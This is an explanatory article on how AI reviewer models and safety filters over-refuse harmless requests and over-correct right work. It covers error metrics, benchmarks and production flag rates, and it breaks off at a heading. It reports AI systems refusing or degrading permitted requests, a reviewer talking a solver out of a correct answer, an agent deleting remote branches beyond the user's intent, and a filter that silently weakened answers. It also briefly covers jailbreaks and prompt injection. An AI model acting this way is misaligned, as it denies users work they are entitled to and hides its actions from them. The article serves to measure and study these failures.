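# Over-refusal and over-correction in AI reviewer models: measuring harm caught against false alarms

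## What is a reviewer model, and how can it do harm?

A reviewer model is an AI model that checks the work of another AI system. It reads a request, an answer or a planned action, and can block, criticise or change it. Developers use reviewers to stop chatbots from helping with weapons or crime, to find bugs in the work of coding assistants, and to check agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands and operating other software. They do this in large part because of the volume of work AI systems produce. Coding systems now produce more code than people can check thoroughly, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a code reviewer built at the AI company OpenAI.

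A reviewer model can make two kinds of error. It can miss something harmful or wrong, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging something acceptable. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the surrounding system does with the flag.

### Filters, critics and correctors

In one invented case, a school caretaker asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. In another, a user asks whether 1900 was a leap year, and the chatbot correctly answers that it was not, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

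A safety filter, also known as a guard model or safety classifier, only decides whether a request or an answer goes through. It can check the user's prompt before the model answers, or the draft answer afterward. *GLiGuard* (2026) labels both as safe or unsafe. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes separate input and output filters for its Claude models. Anthropic trained these filters on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of harmless and harmful categories. A later version, described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reads the prompt and answer together. For example, an answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless without the prompt that uses the phrase to mean chemical reagents.

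An input filter that reacts to "dangerous" and "mix" blocks the caretaker's question before the chatbot writes anything. An output filter may block the draft answer because it names bleach, ammonia and the gas they produce. Either way, the caretaker gets a refusal. The leap-year answer would pass both filters because safety policies do not cover calendars, but the same pass-or-reject design is also used to check correctness. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) puts a "gate" between an agent's finished work and the status "done". Its gates are ordinary programs, but a model used as a gate can make the same errors. A faulty gate would reject the correct leap-year answer and make the chatbot try again.

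A flag doesn't always lead to a refusal. When the biology filter on Anthropic's model Fable 5 flags a request, the request goes to a less capable model, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In the newer constitutional classifiers, a first check that takes little computation passes whatever it flags to a stronger one, so a false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation and the user may never notice it.

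A critic gives a verdict with written criticism, and another model or a person decides what to do about it. OpenAI's code reviewer is a critic that comments on proposed changes, and the programmer may act on a comment or ignore it. Trębacz and colleagues attribute many of the reviewer's possible false alarms to misread intentions. They add that even a correct comment, such as one about a typo in somebody's private research notebook, can do more harm than good.

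With a critic, the caretaker's request does get an answer. The critic writes that the draft explains how to make a poisonous gas, the chatbot takes out the product names, and the caretaker reads advice to follow the label. This needless revision removes the useful part of the answer. In the leap-year case, the critic writes that 1900 must have been a leap year because it is divisible by 4. The criticism sounds reasonable, and the chatbot changes its correct answer to an incorrect "yes".

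*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) contains a real transcript of this. The solving model gave the reference answer, 17, to a geometry problem about circles through sets of three points. The reviewer objected that the 17 sets would not always give 17 distinct circles, cited a known theorem about triangles, and rejected the work. In response, the solving model changed its answer to 7.

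A corrector does the rewriting itself. In the formal setup of *FactCorrector* (2026), a language model produces an answer, a critic model turns the question and answer into feedback, and a "refine model" takes the question, answer and feedback and returns a new answer. One model can fill several of these roles, including when it revises its own work. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) use a prompt that asks a model to judge whether a piece of code meets its requirement, explain any failure, and then provide a repaired version, so a single reply contains both the critique and the correction. If the system delivers only the corrected version, the caretaker receives a vague warning and the other user receives "yes", and neither learns that the original answer was better.

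Changing an answer therefore helps when the first answer was wrong and does harm when it was right, as *ReCrit* (2026) points out for models that face a user's criticism. This is why recovery and damage rates count the two kinds of change separately.

### Reviewing an agent's actions

The natural time to review an agent's action is before it runs, because criticism afterwards cannot restore a deleted database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that reads the riskier commands proposed by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and decides whether they may run. It should stop incidents like one in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*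 (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's counterpart, in which a separate agent approves or denies any action that would leave the sandbox, the restricted area where OpenAI's coding agent Codex may work freely. Such reviewers are now common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 2026 the automated check would replace user approval in new sessions on most of its subscription plans.

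Reviewers of actions often act as both filter and critic. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can pass an action, block it, or give corrective feedback, and they call in a human once the agent has used up its retries. The reviewer in *OSGuard* (2026) labels each proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. If the action is unrelated or unsafe, the reviewer returns a short explanation and the agent proposes something else from the same state.

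Suppose the caretaker asks an agent to email the list of products to the cleaning staff. The reviewer blocks the email because it mentions toxic gases and is going to outside addresses. Anthropic says that a false alarm in its own system leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another path. The retry does little harm if the agent asks the caretaker for permission, but it does more if the agent posts the list, including staff names, on a public page.

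Some false alarms occur because a reviewer misjudges which stage of the process it is reviewing. In *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026), a reviewer checked an agent's tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software, before they ran. The reviewer rejected valid calls as "incomplete" because they contained no results, even though there could be no results until the calls ran.

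### Over-refusal and over-correction

Over-refusal means declining or blocking a request that should have been answered, as happened to the caretaker. Over-correction means rejecting or changing work that was already acceptable, such as when a reviewer changes a correct answer and the user reads that 1900 was a leap year. Jin and Chen also count the verdict alone as over-correction, so a model that rejects correct code over-corrects in their sense even if nobody applies its repair.

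Over-refusal is measured as the share of harmless requests that are refused, and over-correction as the share of initially correct work that the review makes wrong. Over-refusal is easier to notice, because users know they were refused and can rephrase or complain, whereas a spoiled answer looks much like any other. Over-refusal can also happen without a reviewer, since developers train chatbots themselves to decline requests, so we can't tell from a count of refusals alone which part of the system refused.

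### The four cells

Each reviewer verdict falls into one of four categories, depending on what the reviewer decided and what was true. Suppose a filter reads 200 requests, 50 harmful and 150 harmless, and flags 40 of the harmful ones and 15 of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags it | 40 (catches) | 15 (false alarms) | 55 |
| Filter lets it through | 10 (misses) | 135 (correct passes) | 145 |
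| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the reviewer flags (40 of 50, or 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags (15 of 150, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful (40 of 55, or about 73%). Recall and the false-alarm rate are each calculated from a single column, but precision uses both, so it also depends on the base rate, which is how common harmful items are. The same table works for a critic or a corrector, with "wrong" and "right" as the column headings.

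Fields differ on which class they call "positive", so the same kind of error can be a false positive in one paper and a false negative in another. Work on filters usually treats harm as the positive class, so Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure over-refusal by the false-positive rate in *POLY-GUARD*, a benchmark of filters. Jin and Chen treat correct code as the positive class, so rejecting correct code is a "false negative". *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly counts a critic's agreement as the positive verdict, which makes an invented objection to a right answer a false negative. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid the problem by using the terms "false accept" and "false reject".

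| Source | "Positive" means | Name for a false alarm | Name for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | content is unsafe | false positive | false negative |
| Anthropic, on Claude Code | action is dangerous | false positive | false negative |
| Jin and Chen | code is correct | false negative | false positive |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | critic agrees with the answer | false negative | false positive |
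| Bhardwaj and colleagues | (term not used) | false reject | false accept |

The swap also changes recall and precision. With harmless requests as the positive class, the filter above has a recall of 135 out of 150, or 90%, and a precision of 135 out of 145, or 93%. With harmful requests as the positive class, recall was 80% and precision was 73% for the same 200 verdicts.

Some reviewers can give more than two verdicts. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a detector of hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. The detector can allow a case, deny it or refer it to a reviewer. Before filling in the four cells, an evaluator must decide whether a referral counts as a flag. Papers rarely state this choice, though it can greatly change both the recall and the false-alarm rate for the same run.

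### Why one number is never enough

A reviewer that flags everything has perfect recall. On the 200 requests, it catches all 50 harmful ones but also blocks the 150 harmless ones. A reviewer that flags nothing has a false-alarm rate of zero but lets all 50 harmful requests through. Overall accuracy is also a poor way to detect this second reviewer, which is right about 150 of the 200 requests, or 75%, without examining any of them.

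Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that both error rates must be reported together. They consider a gate that accepts everything worse than one that rejects everything, because it issues records certifying that work is finished. Real reviewers fall between these extremes, and their developers can usually move them by changing how serious a problem must be before it triggers a flag. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) argues that a critic can reach any recall by blocking more, so a recall figure means little without the false-alarm rate that accompanies it.

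Some researchers fold the pair into one score. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, ask models to find errors in written physics solutions and report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and of the share of acceptable items that pass:

balanced accuracy = (recall + (1 − false-alarm rate)) / 2

The filter in the table has a balanced accuracy of (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85. Flagging everything scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, and flagging nothing scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. A reviewer that flags items at random also scores 0.5 on average, because its recall and false-alarm rate are equal and cancel out. A filter with 90% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate also scores 0.85, yet it would block 30 of the caretaker's fellow users, while the first filter blocked 15. Balanced accuracy gives the two rates equal weight, but a hospital and a games forum may have good reasons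 to weight them differently.

### Who decides what is acceptable

All of these measures need somebody to decide which column each item belongs in. Correctness can often be tested, since code runs or fails and a sum has one answer, but answer keys contain mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 physics questions from a well-known benchmark and judged the official answer wrong or unphysical in 16. If a reviewer had rejected one of those answers, the rejection would have been counted as a false alarm.

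Safety has no such test, only a written policy. OpenAI's filter gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as input along with the content, and the developer chooses the policy (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI, 2025). *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) labels the same 62 pairs of images under five policies, and the share labeled unsafe ranges from 0% under the most permissive to 59% under the strictest. The strictest policy forbids any physical intimacy, so a filter that flags a picture of a couple embracing is correct under that policy but raises a false alarm under the most permissive one. Published test sets also define harm differently, so *CourtGuard* (2026) has to reverse some of the original labels before it can judge them all by one policy.

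Companies also block some harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in the model's cybersecurity filters, which the company knowingly set to block some requests that are likely benign so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic calls these blocks false positives, and to the user they look like any other refusal of a reasonable request, but the filter is working as intended. A published false-alarm rate may include both deliberate blocks and mistakes. Retraining the filter to classify requests more accurately removes only the mistakes, unless the company also narrows the margin.

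## How is over-refusal by safety filters tested?

Researchers test for over-refusal with harmless requests that look dangerous. Few ordinary test questions do, so they reveal little about over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compares ways of protecting a chatbot from misuse. Under two of them, the chatbot refused fewer than 1% of a mix of science, mathematics and programming questions. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, the same two methods raised its refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points, from 12% without protection.

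### Building a test set

The simplest way to write a safe request that looks unsafe is to use an alarming word in a harmless sense. *XSTest* (2023) has 250 safe prompts, including one about how not to "bomb" a test at school. Another is a request for Harry Potter's criminal history, which would be a privacy problem if he were real. Such a test also includes unsafe requests with similar wording, such as one about bombing a real school, because otherwise a filter that flags nothing would get a perfect score. People or models label each request as safe or unsafe, and the tester runs the filter on all of them to measure its false-alarm rate and its miss rate, the share of unsafe requests it lets through.

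People wrote XSTest by hand, which kept it small. *OR-Bench* (2024) automated the writing and produced about 80,000 prompts. It also counts refusing a borderline request as over-refusal, for example when a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. "Shoplifting" has its usual meaning here, and the request is harmless because of who is asking. Labeling it "safe" means judging the asker's likely intent, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

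Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *FalseReject*, a harder set of 16,000 prompts, by setting models against each other. A model first extracted the people, places, objects and ideas from toxic prompts in existing datasets. A "generator" model turned these into a request that sounded harmful but was not. A "discriminator" model judged whether the request was unsafe and gave comments that the generator used to write the next version. Zhang and colleagues also sent each version to a pool of other models and kept it only if at least one of them refused. An "orchestrator" model then confirmed that the request was harmless. For the 1,100 prompts in the test portion, human annotators also checked the requests and kept those that seemed sensitive but that a model could answer safely given enough context.

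Because of this selection, the test is difficult, and a FalseReject score does not estimate how often users get refused. A fixed group of models rejected 40% of FalseReject prompts on average, compared with 12% for XSTest and 6% for OR-Bench. Some model had already refused each of the FalseReject prompts, and a different pool of models would have selected different prompts.

To build the POLY-GUARD test set, Kang and colleagues extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 real policies and had models with weak safeguards write examples that broke each rule. A model then rewrote each unsafe example into a safe one on the same topic. The set has more than 100,000 examples in eight fields, including finance, law and education, where earlier tests of filters had few or none.

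### Newer tests for hidden instructions, biology and agents

Some test sets focus on one kind of trigger. NotInject contains harmless prompts with words typical of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the filter Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard, a filter from Alibaba, went from 0% to 3.5%. NotInject has no unsafe prompts, so it needs a companion set of real attacks.

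*RefusalBench* (2026) pairs 141 prompts about biological research with a control set of 15 requests that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time. Each control request seeks a usable procedure with an explicit harmful aim and no defensive or medical purpose. The controls help identify models that score well on the research prompts only because they answer everything. Because the control set is small, a model that always answers one of its requests and refuses the rest reaches only 93% and fails.

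Tests of agents have to consider permissions and history as well as wording. For example, a request to send a file can be acceptable only after a manager approves it. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) covers agents that use tools over long tasks. It first checks the agent's refusal against the rules and authorizations in force. If these don't settle whether the refusal was justified, a judge model decides.

*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how earlier refusals affect an agent's handling of later tasks. The experimenters put examples of refusals into the conversation and then gave the agent ordinary tasks. With no refusals in the history, seven open models wrongly declined between 0% and 15.7% of these tasks. After 20 refusals, Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 0% to 14.8%, while Qwen3-30B-A3B's stayed below 1%. A test that presents each request in a new conversation would miss this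 effect.

### Deciding what counts as a refusal

A filter gives an explicit verdict, but a chatbot can decline in many ways, so testers need a method to recognize refusals. Many tests search replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which can miss subtler refusals. Zhang and colleagues used a judge model instead. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that a safety filter is a poor choice for detecting refusals because a polite refusal contains nothing unsafe, so the filter passes it and the over-refusal goes uncounted.

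Many replies also fall between refusing and complying. Zhang and colleagues tested 29 models and sorted their replies into direct refusals, full answers and "safe partial compliance", in which the model helps with the harmless reading of a request and avoids the rest. DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 88% of the FalseReject prompts and gave at least partial help on almost all of them. Llama-3.1-405B fully answered 56% and gave at least partial help on 75%. Microsoft's Phi-4 models gave partial answers to roughly 30–40% of the prompts, so their apparent over-refusal depends heavily on whether the tester counts partial answers as refusals. Larger models did not do consistently better than smaller ones.

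A model can also do well on harmless prompts because it has almost no safeguards. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3 8B only on general reasoning examples. It gave useful answers to 97% of the FalseReject prompts but responded safely to only 17% of the prompts in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

### Refusal rates of leading models

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the main over-refusal test sets in August 2026. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed. On XSTest the models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts, or one to seven of the 250. Differences this small can't rank models reliably, because a few doubtful labels could reverse the order. FalseReject still separated the models, with refusal rates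 from 15.2% to 45.2%.

Chance also affects these rates, because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Jordan collected four more replies to each refused prompt outside the clearly harmful set. Depending on the model, 9 to 144 of these prompts received both refusals and other replies.

Jordan counted blocks by the companies' filters separately from refusals by the models. On the hard portion of OR-Bench, Anthropic's filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused 6.2%. Counting only the model's refusals would have missed most of the unanswered requests. Some of the blocks may have been deliberate, since Anthropic has described setting a safety margin in the filters of another of its models.

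Some filters flag prompts in the full OR-Bench set only slightly more often than ordinary requests. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, flagged 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts (2.2%) and 11 of 805 everyday instructions (1.4%). Two other detectors flagged at most two of the OR-Bench prompts, but they were weaker at stopping attacks. *HE-Guardrail* attributes their low false-alarm rates to more permissive rules.

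### False alarms and misses side by side

The most useful comparisons report both error rates on the same material. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 filters on prompts, final answers, and reasoning traces, the intermediate text that some models write before they answer. Of the 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57% are unsafe, and the rest come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Four models responded to the prompts, which gave 5,000 usable sets of prompt, reasoning and answer. Three other models voted on whether each part was safe, and people labeled the cases where the models could not quote evidence for the majority's verdict.

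Google's ShieldGemma filters and Meta's LlamaGuard-2 had false-alarm rates far above their miss rates on all three kinds of text. Six filters had much higher miss rates than false-alarm rates: LlamaGuard-1, the 8B version of LlamaGuard-3, LlamaGuard-4, WildGuard, NemotronGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Only a few were balanced. Fourteen of the 18 filters did best on prompts and worst on reasoning traces. Alarming text is more common in traces because the model may discuss a dangerous request at length before refusing it.

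The table adds two filters from other studies. HaloGuard 2.0, from the paper of the same name (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026), checks an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. LR-Guard, from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026), compares a safe and an unsafe reading of a prompt before classifying it. The version shown here was trained on the WildGuard training data. The PolyGuard-8B filter is unrelated to the POLY-GUARD test set.

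| Filter | Text it checked | Test set | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | prompts | TRACE | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | reasoning traces | TRACE | 15.8% | 13.7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | final answers | TRACE | 14.8% | 10.6% |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | answers | XSTest | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | answers | WildGuard | 4.9% | 30.1% |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | answers | Aegis 2.0 | 27.0% | 7.9% |
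| LR-Guard | prompts | XSTest | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| LR-Guard | prompts | WildGuard | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| LR-Guard | prompts | Aegis 2.0 | 40.1% | 6.0% |

A filter's measured false-alarm rate depends at least as much on the test set as on the filter. LR-Guard wrongly flagged 4% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 40% of those in Aegis 2.0, a safety dataset from Nvidia. HaloGuard's false-alarm rate was also several times higher on Aegis than on two other test sets. When Islam and colleagues trained LR-Guard on Aegis data instead, its false-alarm rate on Aegis fell to 16.5%, while its miss rate rose to 9.7%. This suggests that much of the 40% arose because Aegis defines "unsafe" differently from LR-Guard's original training data.

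The same filter can flag too much on one benchmark and too little on another. ShieldGemma flagged too much on TRACE, but when Kang and colleagues ran its 9B version on POLY-GUARD, it caught only 1% of the harmful finance examples. Google designed ShieldGemma to detect sexual content, dangerous content, hate and harassment, so its policy mostly doesn't cover financial wrongdoing. The two teams may also have set it up differently. Across all 19 filters that Kang and colleagues tested, misses were a bigger problem than false alarms. On social media content, the filters averaged 70% precision and 48% recall, which means they missed about half of the harmful examples on average.

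### What F1 hides

Many papers rank filters by F1, a single score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In terms of counts, this is the same as:

F1 = 2 × catches / (2 × catches + false alarms + misses)

False alarms and misses enter the second formula only as a sum, so F1 can't show which kind of error a filter makes. In the earlier example of 50 harmful and 150 harmless requests, a stricter and a more lenient filter can get exactly the same F1 as the original one:

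| Filter | Catches | Misses | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 10 | 15 | 0.76 |
| Stricter | 48 | 2 | 28 | 0.76 |
| More lenient | 32 | 18 | 2 | 0.76 |

The stricter filter blocks 28 people with harmless requests, and the lenient one blocks two but lets through nine times as many harmful requests. Two real filters in TRACE differ in a similar way. On final answers, LlamaGuard-2 and LlamaGuard-4 had similar F1 scores (63.4% and 62.9%), but LlamaGuard-2's errors were mostly false alarms and LlamaGuard-4's were mostly missed harm.

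These scores are also worse than they look, because flagging every answer would score almost as well. About 45% of the final answers in TRACE are unsafe, so a filter that flagged every answer would have a precision of 45%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 62%. Neither LlamaGuard model exceeds that F1 by more than about 1.5 points. For prompts, of which 57% are unsafe, flagging everything gives an F1 of about 73%, and six of the 18 filters scored lower.

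F1 also depends on how common harm is in the test set, because rarer harm lowers precision. Lenin and colleagues report an average F1 of 83.6% for the English version of HaloGuard 2.0 and 83.1% for a multilingual version, each on its own tests. The English version had a false-alarm rate of 14.3% and a miss rate of 19.5%, while the multilingual version had much lower rates of 6.1% and 7.5%. But harm was rarer in the multilingual test, where 16.6% of answers were unsafe, compared with about half in the English tests.

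For both versions, the share of harmful answers missed is larger than the share of safe answers wrongly flagged. Lenin and colleagues describe the two error profiles as opposite because the multilingual version made 1,482 false alarms and only 360 misses, which is true of the counts but not the rates.

### Errors in the tests themselves

Labels in safety tests can be wrong. Lenin and colleagues checked 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of the HaloGuard filter against their written safety policy. They attributed 66.6% to the filter, 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to differences between their policy and the benchmark's. The shares exceed 100% because some errors had two causes. By this count, the filter was not at fault in about a third of the cases.

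That third is probably not a reliable correction for other filters. The judges were HaloGuard's own developers, who applied their own policy and had an interest in finding fault with the labels. They looked only at cases where the filter and the label disagreed, so they would have missed any wrong label that the filter matched. The published shares also don't separate false alarms from misses, so they can't be used to adjust either rate.

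Scores can also rise because developers have become familiar with a test. Lenin and colleagues kept test items and near copies out of HaloGuard's training data, but they designed some of its later training examples around its mistakes on the six English benchmarks that they then used to evaluate it. They also chose the filter's flagging thresholds on those benchmarks. To see how much that helped, they chose thresholds on one half of each benchmark and scored the filter on the other half, and the average F1 fell only from 83.6% to 83.3%. This check doesn't measure how much the targeted training examples helped.

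Training can reduce over-refusal much more on test prompts that resemble the training data than on other prompts. In FalseReject, the training and test prompts come from the same process. When Zhang and colleagues added the FalseReject training examples to a general training set for Llama-3 8B, the share of FalseReject test prompts that received a useful answer rose from 57% to 99%. On the hard portion of OR-Bench, which other researchers wrote, the share rose from 45% to 65%. The OR-Bench gain is the better guide to how the model would handle unfamiliar requests.

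Test prompts can also differ from what people normally ask. The generator behind FalseReject was designed to make each request look more unsafe than the last, whereas someone with an ordinary question about cleaning products isn't trying to sound dangerous. Some evaluations therefore add real conversations. TRACE includes them in its safe prompts, and *PGuard* (2026) reports false alarms on real harmless traffic as well as on XSTest and OR-Bench. Sets of alarming-looking prompts are useful for comparing filters on difficult requests, but an operator can't use them to predict how many customers a filter will block.

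## How many false alarms do safety filters raise in real use?

Harmful requests are rare in most real traffic, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than catches. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter with 95% recall catches 95 of them and misses five. If its false-alarm rate is 0.5%, it also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Its precision is therefore:

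95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 2%

At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the filter raises about 53 false alarms for every harmful request it catches. If the rate were 0.05%, it would raise about 500 false alarms in total, and its precision would rise to 95 / 595, or about 16%. Better recall would hardly help, because a filter that caught all 100 harmful requests but kept the 0.5% false-alarm rate would still have a precision of about 2%. For half of the filter's flags to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one in 10,000 harmless requests.

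The original filter would have a precision of 99.5% on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Precision also depends on how much the policy covers, because more requests break a policy against insults and sexual content than one against nerve agents. If 10,000 of the million requests broke the policy, the same filter's precision would be about 66%.

When harm is rare, almost every flag is a false alarm, so the share of all requests that a filter flags is close to its false-alarm rate. In the first example, the filter flags 0.51% of all requests and its false-alarm rate is 0.50%. This is convenient for companies, which can count flags automatically but need people to judge whether each flag was right. Readers can treat a published flag rate as a rough ceiling on the false-alarm rate.

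### Test prompts and ordinary requests

Alibaba's PGuard, from November 2026, is a filter that reads the internal signals of the chatbot it protects, which avoids running a second large model. *PGuard* reports false alarm rates for six variants of the filter. On the harmless but alarming-looking prompts of XSTest and OR-Bench, the variants' average rates ranged from 6.1% to 16.1%. On text requests described as real-world benign traffic, they ranged from 3.7% to 5.1%. The three variants that can read images flagged between 0.1% and 0.6% of harmless requests that included images.

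The "traffic" in this comparison comes from public datasets, and the text average gives equal weight to two very different ones. Every variant flagged less than 0.6% of Alpaca, a collection of mostly simple instructions written by a language model, but between 7.0% and 9.6% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The average near 4% therefore depends on the equal weighting. WildChat also contains some toxic conversations, and if any remained in the test, correctly flagging them would count as a false alarm.

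Filters also rank differently on the two kinds of request. The table shows this for two PGuard variants and two other filters from the same tests. "EMA" and "GRU" are two ways of combining signals from earlier in the text.

| Filter | XSTest and OR-Bench (average) | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.3% |
| PGuard, EMA version on Qwen3-8B | 6.1% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
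| GradSafe | 10.4% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| PGuard, GRU version on Qwen3.5-9B | 13.7% | 0.5% | 7.0% |

YuFeng-XGuard flagged the fewest test prompts of the four but about seven times as many WildChat requests as GradSafe. GradSafe flagged few WildChat requests, but it was also much worse at detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. One PGuard variant flagged more than twice as many test prompts as the other, but the two flagged WildChat requests at nearly the same rate. An operator who expected far fewer false alarms after choosing between them on over-refusal scores alone would probably see almost no reduction.

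### Constitutional classifiers on live traffic

Anthropic has published flag rates from its own users' traffic for two generations of its constitutional classifiers. In January 2025, it tested filters for chemical-weapons information on 5,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, which Anthropic reported was not a statistically significant increase. An earlier prototype, tuned to withstand attacks, refused far more. In automated tests, the improved filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

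The second-generation filter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran it on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, recording what it would have blocked without blocking anything. A first check that uses little compute passed 5.5% of the traffic to a stronger one, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests. That figure includes correct flags as well as false alarms.

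The paper presents this as a fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the older number is an increase in refusals on a small sample, and the newer one is a flag rate on a month of traffic to a different model. The paper also gives a production rate of 0.073% for its own version of the older design. The new system flags about a third less than that, a much smaller improvement than the fall from 0.38% suggests. Two intermediate designs flagged even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final system takes about an eighth as much compute to run as the less demanding of those two, and attackers found serious weaknesses in it less often.

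Anthropic set the older design and one of the intermediate designs to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public dataset. In production they flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of traffic, so their rates on WildChat were about 1.4 and 2.6 times their live rates. PGuard's rates on WildChat are about 70 to 95 times higher than 0.1%, but PGuard looks for 29 categories of risk. A filter with a narrow policy has far fewer harmless topics it could mistake for forbidden ones.

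### The Fable 5 filters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with much broader filters. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. A small group of approved organizations got the same model with some filters removed, under the name Mythos 5. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged Fable 5 request goes to a less capable model, at that time Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. This rerouting is called a fallback. Anthropic said it had tuned the filters conservatively to release the model quickly. It warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

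A session can contain many requests, so this figure can't be compared with the 0.05% for constitutional classifiers. The effect on users also lasts beyond the flagged request. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that after one fallback, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to Opus 4.8. Suppose there are 100 sessions of 20 requests each, and in five of them the filter flags the fifth request. The same events then give three different rates:

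- The filter triggers in 5% of sessions.
- It flags 0.25% of requests (5 of 2,000).
- The weaker model answers 4% of requests (80 of 2,000), because it handles the fifth request and the 15 that follow in each affected session.

Bricken and colleagues warn developers about a related counting error. Only the response in which the switch to the weaker model happens carries a marker, so a developer who counts markers will miss that model's later answers. The effect of a false alarm also depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), developers who connect to the model through the company's main programming interface get no fallback unless they set one up. Without one, the request fails, so the same false alarm disrupts these users more.

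Flags are also spread unevenly across subjects, which an average over all sessions doesn't show. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports tests by two outside evaluation companies. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. A biologist would therefore run into the filters almost constantly, while a novelist might never see them. The school caretaker's question about cleaning products might well have gone to Opus 4.8, since the launch filters sent most chemistry questions there.

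#### From hidden to visible

Fable 5 had another filter, aimed at people building competing AI models. At launch, when this filter flagged a request, such as one about the infrastructure for training a large language model, the system made Fable 5 less effective without telling the user. The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to the policy in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) by quoting the system card's original wording. Anthropic estimated that the filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). That estimate includes the people the filter was meant to stop.

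Users objected strongly, and within two days of the launch Anthropic apologized and announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible filter to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said a hidden filter could have a narrower target, and it had expected "very few false positives". It told Fortune that users might now see more false positives while it refined the filters.

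Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the claim of very few false positives, because a user who received a weakened answer could not tell that a filter had weakened it. Making the filter visible probably increased false alarms, but it also let users notice and report them.

#### Suspension and return

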